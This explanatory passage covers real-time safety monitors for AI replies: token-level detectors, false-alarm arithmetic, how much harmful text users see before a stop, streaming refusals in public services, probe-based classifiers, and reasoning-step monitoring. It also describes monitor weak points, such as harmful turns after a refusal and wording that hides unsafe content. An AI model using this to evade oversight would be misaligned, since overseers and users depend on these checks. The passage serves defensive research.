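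The program counts the tokens whose score exceeds a threshold and ends the reply when the count reaches k. Raising k increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but the monitor then caught about 91% of harmful replies instead of 99%. A service for children might therefore choose a lower k than a customer helpline.

The table compares this monitor with classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on complete replies. Each figure is the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies. In the fragment tests, the classifier or monitor judged the reply again after every token.

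| Underlying model | Whole-reply classifier on complete replies | Whole-reply classifier on fragments | Token-level monitor on fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The token-level monitor did about as well on fragments as the classifiers did on complete replies, and on the largest model it did better.

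### Why fragments mislead a whole-reply classifier

A classifier trained on complete replies can misclassify a partial one, because the text that would make the reply harmless may not have been generated yet. For example, a reply might restate a dangerous request in its first sentence and then decline it. The first sentence alone looks much like the start of a harmful answer, and the classifier was not trained to account for text still to come.

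Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose a classifier has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token and the errors are independent. Over a harmless reply of 300 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

In practice, neighbouring fragments are almost identical and the errors occur together, so the true figure would be lower. Requiring several flagged tokens before stopping also helps. CSTI collects evidence at three steps but avoids the problem by making only one decision, after step 15.

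Most of the errors in the table are false alarms, which fits this explanation. On fragments, the largest whole-reply classifier caught 98.4% of harmful replies but also stopped 36.8% of harmless ones. It would have done about as well by ignoring the reply and judging only the request. In the whole dataset, 98.8% of harmful replies and 37.5% of harmless ones answer a harmful prompt. A rule that stopped every reply to a harmful prompt would have a macro F1 of about 78.3, while the classifier scored 78.6. The classifier was probably reacting to the subject of the conversation before it could tell whether the model was helping. The token-level monitor of the same size stopped only 2.3% of harmless replies, so it must have distinguished most refusals and safe answers from harmful answers to similar requests.

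### What the user has already read

On average, the monitor stopped a harmful reply after the first 18%. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the replies, so a stop at 18% withholds about four fifths of them, but the user may already have read the rest. For the fifth of stopped replies that were caught latest, the user could have read 125 words or more.

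A monitor that sees the request can stop a reply early partly because a reply to a dangerous request is likely to be harmful if it begins without a refusal. Replies that turn harmful later are more difficult. In one example from Li and colleagues, a reply first condemned poaching and then introduced instructions with the word "However". They report that the monitor detected this shift, but the average of 18% is little evidence of how well it handles such replies in general.

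An operator can reduce how much of a stopped reply the user sees by delaying the text. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the service holds back the latest 100, the reply starts to appear two seconds later, but the user sees nothing of a reply that the monitor stops within its first 100 tokens (about 75 words). A longer delay hides more but makes the service feel slower, and holding back the entire reply is the same as filtering it at the end.

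### Interrupted replies in public services

AI companies already interrupt replies in this way. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that classifiers can end a reply while it is streaming. The developer's program then receives the stop reason "refusal", along with a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. When the model itself writes a refusal, it arrives as ordinary text. An interruption does not count as a technical error, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice it.

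When Anthropic stops a response partway, it cannot recall the text it has already sent. Its *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it, but a developer who shows each token immediately can only remove the text after the user has had a chance to read it. Anthropic charges for the text it streamed before the interruption, but charges nothing if the refusal comes before any output.

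Anthropic also warns that refusals will continue after an interruption unless the developer removes or rewords the message that triggered it, or clears the conversation. Another option is to send the request to a different Claude model. According to a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second model can either start the reply over or continue from the point where the classifier interrupted the first model. Continuing saves work if the interruption was a false alarm. But if the classifier was right, the second model starts with part of a harmful answer already written, and models trained to refuse are least likely to do so in that situation. Preventing the rest would then depend on the second model's own refusals and any classifiers that check its output.

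Public services also need much lower false-positive rates than the image experiments used. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) could already check replies as they streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) covers a later version and compares several detectors, each set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary chats. One is a linear probe that reads hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. It resisted attacks better than the smallest separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with separate classifiers improved robustness and reduced computation.

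In the example of 10,000 requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would stop about 10 harmless requests instead of 495. We can't tell how many unsafe prompts CSTI would catch at that rate, because its tests used only 300 harmless prompts, and a detector with that rate would usually stop none of them.

### Stopping during the reasoning

A monitor has more time with a reasoning model if the service hides the chain of thought, because the monitor can act before the user sees any of the answer. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks every step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Its safety score weights a list of sensitive words at 0.3, a small model that judges the step's meaning at 0.5, and a check of how the step fits into the rest of the reasoning at 0.2. If the score is clearly unsafe, the program stops the generation. If the score is doubtful, the program rephrases the step several times and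 scores each version. If those scores vary widely, which suggests that the wording is hiding unsafe content, the program rewrites the step.

On 195 attack prompts, this method reduced the attack success rate from 59.0% to 12.3%, while a filter on the final output reduced it only to 45.1%. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because a better filter might have caught many of the answers that this one missed. Rewriting doubtful steps added little safety, since the success rate without it was 13.9%, a difference of three prompts. But rewriting made the replies much more useful. Their average quality rating was 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.1 when the program cut off doubtful steps.

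The checks also lowered average accuracy on harmless tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming from 78.8% to 71.9%. Pan and colleagues suggest this happened because some questions looked risky and triggered a rewrite or a stop.

These monitors also depend on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how well today's oversight would hold up as models become more capable, and on what could weaken it.
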